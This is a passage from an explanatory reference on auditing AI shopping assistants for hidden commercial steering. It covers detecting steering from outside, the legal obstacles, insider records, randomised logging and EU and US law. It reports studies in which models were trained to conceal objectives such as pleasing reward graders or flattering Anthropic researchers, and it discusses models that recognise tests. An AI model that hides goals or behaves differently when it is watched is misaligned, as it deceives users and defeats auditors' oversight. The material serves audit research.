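Intent is even harder to establish from outside. Suppose an operator regularly tests two versions of its assistant on customers and keeps the one that earns more. After a year of these tests, the assistant favours paying firms, though nobody told it to. Its answers could be identical to those of an assistant explicitly instructed to favour them. Only internal records could show whether staff noticed the shift and decided to keep it. Users lose the same amount either way, so an auditor can report the harm without claiming to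 know the motive.

### When the operator or the model recognises a test

Operators watch for automated traffic for reasons such as fraud and overload, so they may recognise an auditor's accounts and could then give them different answers from the ones customers get. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to cut their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Casper and colleagues warn that AI developers who know an auditor's tests can change the system's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying problem.

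A model may also recognise a test without any help from the operator. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examines tests in which one AI model sets programming tasks for another. A third model saw pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the test in only 4.6% of pairs. This rose to 32.8% when the model setting the tasks could use real instructions, tools and code. Random guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time.

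Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic tests, so a recognisable test can still give the right result. Kissane and colleagues caution that other models might behave differently. The same approach also did not make tests of ordinary chat more realistic.

An audit through a consumer website uses the assistant's real instructions and tools, so only the account and the request can reveal that it is a test. The judging model in the programming study rated harmful or strange requests as most suspicious, even when they came from real users. A question about headphones is neither harmful nor strange, so the operator is more likely to recognise the account than the model is to recognise the test.

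Auditors usually compare the answers their test accounts receive with answers donated by real users. If paying firms get a larger share of recommendations among donors, the operator may be treating the test accounts differently, but the donors' histories could also explain the gap. If histories explain it, equally famous firms that don't pay should do better among donors about as often as paying firms do. A gap that appears only for paying firms is more suspicious.

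### Terms of service and legal threats

An operator that recognises an auditor can also shut the audit down. Imana and colleagues describe how Facebook blocked accounts that researchers used for audits, broke their tools by changing its programming interfaces, and threatened legal action against researchers who collected data from its pages. Facebook also closed accounts belonging to New York University's Ad Observatory, a project that studied political advertising.

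Terms of service often forbid automated collection or false account details, and an audit with simulated users may need both. In the United States, researchers have worried that breaking such terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Christian Sandvig and other researchers challenged the Act in court, and in 2020 a federal judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under it. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a company can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract.

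An auditor should get legal advice for each country involved before collecting anything. It also helps to keep the number of requests low, use the auditor's own accounts where possible, and record why each departure from the terms of service was necessary. Buying API access may reduce the legal risk, but then the auditor is not testing the product that consumers use.

### What inside access adds

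Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access beyond black-box testing. With white-box access, the auditor can study a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity, and can train it further. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the same things. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and runs the system, including its code, data, documents and internal test results.

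For an audit of steering, outside-the-box access is probably the most useful kind. The operator can apply a commission rate in the search tool that selects the products, so the rate may never enter the model. An auditor with access to the model's weights but not the search tool would then find no sign of it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum every auditor should have, because it gives concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves. That evidence is still useful after auditors get inside access, since a document may describe a version of the assistant that the operator has since replaced, or a policy it never put into practice. But the value of testing doesn't justify withholding the documents. Google argued to the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its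 source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

The table lists the records that an auditor of a shopping assistant should ask for.

| Record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| The options found, ranked and rejected for a sample of requests, with their scores | Whether paying firms gain in the search, the ranking or the final choice |
| The hidden instructions, with the date of every change | Whether the operator told the assistant to favour anyone |
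| Payment terms for each firm, with rates and dates | Which options belong to the favoured group, and when the incentive changed |
| Dates of model and search updates | Whether an update could explain a sudden shift |
| Training data and grading rules for recommendations | Whether training rewarded the assistant for choosing paying firms |
| Results of trials on customers, including effects on revenue | Whether staff knew that a change favoured paying firms |
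| Rules for treating accounts differently, including suspected bots | Whether test accounts got the same product as customers |
| Purchases, returns and complaints for each recommended option | Whether people who followed the advice were worse off |

The auditor should choose the sample of requests, since an operator could pick flattering ones. The auditor should also include their own test conversations. If the operator's record of one of these doesn't match what the auditor saw on screen, the other records are also in doubt.

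With the operator's cooperation, the auditor could measure steering almost exactly as this reference defines it. The operator would rerun a set of saved requests with every commission set to zero and everything else unchanged. The change in the paying firms' share would be S, apart from random variation. This test would still miss any preference the model had already learned from past commissions, so the table includes the training data.

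### The search for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic exercise that gives some idea of how much inside access helps. Researchers trained a language model to please the automated graders used in training, including by catering to their supposed odd tastes, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

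One failure is weak evidence, because the fourth team might have been unlucky or less skilled. Human teams also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes how the company then gave the task to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. To succeed, the agents needed a search tool for the training data and tools for examining the model's internal activity. The researchers also used this exercise while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on a new case.

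In one run, an agent examining the model's internal activity suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by chatting with it. An outside auditor could have measured the same excess by asking many questions about drinks, but might well have suspected a deal with a water company. The real cause was a quirk the model had learned in training.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of search on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtle self-promotion or a preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made as many as ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

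| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model and set its instructions | 35.5% |
| Also have it continue pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Also have it write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Also write the start of its replies | 51.6% |
| Also push its internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the middle three rows, a second model wrote the inputs for the investigator. Without that help, the same tools did no better than chat alone. Pushing the model towards honesty made the results worse, because the model often claimed faults it didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. Some tools that examined internal activity helped with the models that were easiest to investigate, but none matched the best tools that didn't need such access.

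This doesn't necessarily contradict the lesson of Anthropic's exercise, because the investigator never had a tool for searching the training data. The tools in the middle three rows also required control over the exact text the model received. Sheshadri and colleagues count them as black-box tools, but ordinary users of a chatbot's website can't control that text or replace the operator's instructions. An outside auditor of a consumer product therefore has even less access than the investigator in the first row had.

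One of the hidden behaviours was giving only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. The model behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting, because it had no reason to claim to work for Anthropic. When the investigator could have the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model generated users from Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model. An assistant that steers only one kind of customer would be similarly hard to catch from outside.

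The success rates don't measure how often an audit would wrongly accuse an operator, because every model in the test had something for auditors to find. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and can't make ten guesses and call the audit a success if one is right.

### Learning from recommendations made at random

Even the records in the table don't show how satisfied users would have been with products the assistant didn't recommend. An operator can fill this gap with randomised logging, which means choosing at random between options that its system rates about equally good and recording each option's probability of being chosen. Users should lose little because the options are nearly equal.

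Suppose headphones A and B are two such options, and A's maker pays commission. The assistant recommends A to gym users with probability 0.8 and to office users with probability 0.2. A month later, the operator asks 1,000 users whether they are satisfied.

| Users | Satisfied with A | Satisfied with B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 gym users | 340 of 400 | 90 of 100 |
| 500 office users | 55 of 100 | 240 of 400 |

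Altogether, 79% of the people who were told to buy A are satisfied (395 of 500), compared with 66% for B (330 of 500). But B did better within each group. A's overall rate is higher only because most of its buyers were gym users, who are easier to please.

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by dividing each outcome by the probability of the recommendation that led to it. A gym user had an 80% chance of getting A, so each one who got it stands for 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 gym users. Each office user who got A stands for five. If the assistant had recommended A to everyone, the estimated share of satisfied users would be

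(340 ÷ 0.8 + 55 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 1,000 = (425 + 275) ÷ 1,000 = 70%.

For B, it would be

(90 ÷ 0.2 + 240 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 1,000 = (450 + 300) ÷ 1,000 = 75%.

The assistant's actual recommendations satisfied 725 people, and recommending B to everyone would have satisfied about 750. Recommending A therefore left about 25 more people in every 1,000 dissatisfied. This difference measures how much the recommendations hurt users, which is the part of the harm we know least about from outside studies. It doesn't prove that the commission caused the recommendations.

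With only two groups, the auditor could have compared gym users and office users separately. Weighting becomes more useful when the probabilities depend on dozens of details about each user, because the auditor needs only the recorded probability, not the reasons for it.

The estimate becomes unreliable when some probabilities are very small. If the assistant recommends an option with a probability of 0.01, each person who gets it counts as 100 people, so one more satisfied buyer among 1,000 users raises the estimate by 10 percentage points. An option with no chance of being recommended has no outcomes to weight, which gives the operator a way to hide steering. If commissions help decide which options count as "nearly equal", a better product from a firm that doesn't pay them may never enter the draw. The auditor therefore needs the rule for choosing those options as well as the log.

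Assistants already vary their answers at random, but this variation is more useful if someone knows the probability of each answer. An operator could estimate these probabilities by rerunning the same request many times with the same model, search results and user history.

### Audits that add noise for privacy

Operators often refuse to share records like these because they contain personal data or trade secrets. Imana and colleagues propose a compromise for social media. The auditor sends the platform a piece of content, such as a job advertisement, and a list of people whose gender or race the auditor knows. The platform uses its algorithm to score how relevant the advertisement is to each person, adds random noise, and returns only the noisy scores. The auditor then compares these scores between groups.

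The noise follows a standard called differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single person from the results. The noise largely averages out over many people, so the auditor can still detect a difference between groups. For the fairness measure Imana and colleagues studied, the auditor needs about four times as many people as without noise, and never more than 6.34 times as many. If the same factors applied to the headphone audit, which needed 1,094 answers in each arm, it would need about 4,400 in each arm, and at most 6,936. An audit of recommendations would use a different measure, so these figures are only a rough guide.

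For an assistant, the auditor could send a set of requests and ask for noisy scores for each product, with commissions on and off. The platform would keep its code and model secret. But the auditor would have to trust that the scores came from the system that customers use, so they would still need to compare the scores with answers from the website. Imana and colleagues worked out the design in theory but did not test it with a platform.

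Companies sometimes accept outside checks under strong legal pressure. Facebook agreed in a June 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice to change how it delivers housing advertisements and to let an outside reviewer verify the changes.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators and some researchers a legal right to information from the largest online services. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which puts it under the Act's strictest rules. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the new duties apply by January 2027.

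OpenAI will have to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, and before it introduces features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks listed in Article 34 include harm to fundamental rights, among them consumer protection, so an auditor has a good argument that commercial steering belongs in the assessment. The argument isn't conclusive, because most of the debate about the designation has concerned elections, children and mental health.

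Three other articles matter most to auditors.

Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, at the company's expense. The audit firm gets access to internal data, but its job is to check whether the company has met its duties under the Act. So the firm might not measure any steering, only confirm that OpenAI assessed the risk of it.

Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data to study systemic risks. For ChatGPT, the regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. An auditor could use the same route to ask for candidate lists or the dates of commission agreements. OpenAI could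 object that these are trade secrets, and the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the Act includes safeguards for trade secrets.

Legal access may be slow. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications under Article 40 by the end of 2025, and that the applicants withdrew six.

Article 40(12) lets a wider group of researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, use data that is publicly accessible on the service. This suits social media, where anyone can read a public post, but it is less clear what the provision covers in ChatGPT, where each answer appears in a private conversation.

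Article 39 requires a public repository of advertisements, which may be the most immediately useful part of the Act for an auditor. According to PPC Land, the repository must show each ad's content, advertiser, dates, targeting and reach until a year after the ad last ran. An auditor could use it to find which firms advertise in ChatGPT and when each campaign began, then check whether ChatGPT recommends those firms more often afterward. That would make the before-and-after comparisons described earlier much easier. The repository might not include commissions on completed purchases, though, since those aren't payments for showing an ad.

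Article 26 requires a label on each ad, but it applies to online platforms, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. PPC Land nevertheless includes the article in its list of ChatGPT's duties.

Enforcement takes time even when the duties are clear. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because of failures in its ad repository. The shopping site Temu got its first fine two years after its designation. An auditor who needs evidence in 2027 shouldn't count on the Commission to provide it.

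### Does the law cover the answer or only the search?

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. It isn't settled how far the designation extends beyond the search function. This matters for steering because ChatGPT may recommend an option without searching.

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. On this view, the Act should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. Similarly, it should apply to a list of headphones on sale, but may not apply to advice about which pair to buy.

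Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Act may apply more broadly. Article 34 covers risks from a service's "related systems", and they say the chat function is arguably one. Even if it isn't, they argue, the risk assessment has to consider how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. The European Commission has also said it can investigate "any related system".

The legal definition gives some support to the broader view. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains that a search engine is a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and "returns results in any format". An answer that ChatGPT writes after searching the web could be such a result. An answer that the model writes from memory is harder to fit into that definition. If only the first kind counts, whether the Act covers an answer to the same question about headphones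 could depend on whether the assistant searches the web.

MLex reported that a group of members of the European Parliament has asked the Commission whether the two functions are one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps. Until the Commission or a court settles this, researchers who apply for data have a stronger case if they study answers that involved a web search. This is another reason to record whether the assistant searched.

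### Consumer law in the United States and Britain

American and British consumer law gives researchers no comparable right to a company's records. It deals mainly with what a company tells its customers or hides from them.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. The commission's guidance on endorsements requires people who recommend a product to disclose a payment if it would affect how much others trust the recommendation. It is less clear how that guidance applies when an AI system writes the recommendation. In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading statements and omissions, including hiding that a message is commercial. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide for itself whether a company has broken these rules, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

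An operator's own promises matter a lot under such laws. OpenAI has told users that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If an audit found that ads did influence them, a regulator could treat that statement as misleading without first deciding how an AI system should choose headphones. Both regulators can also compel companies to hand over documents, so a well-designed outside audit could lead to an investigation with access to the instructions and commission rates the auditor never saw.
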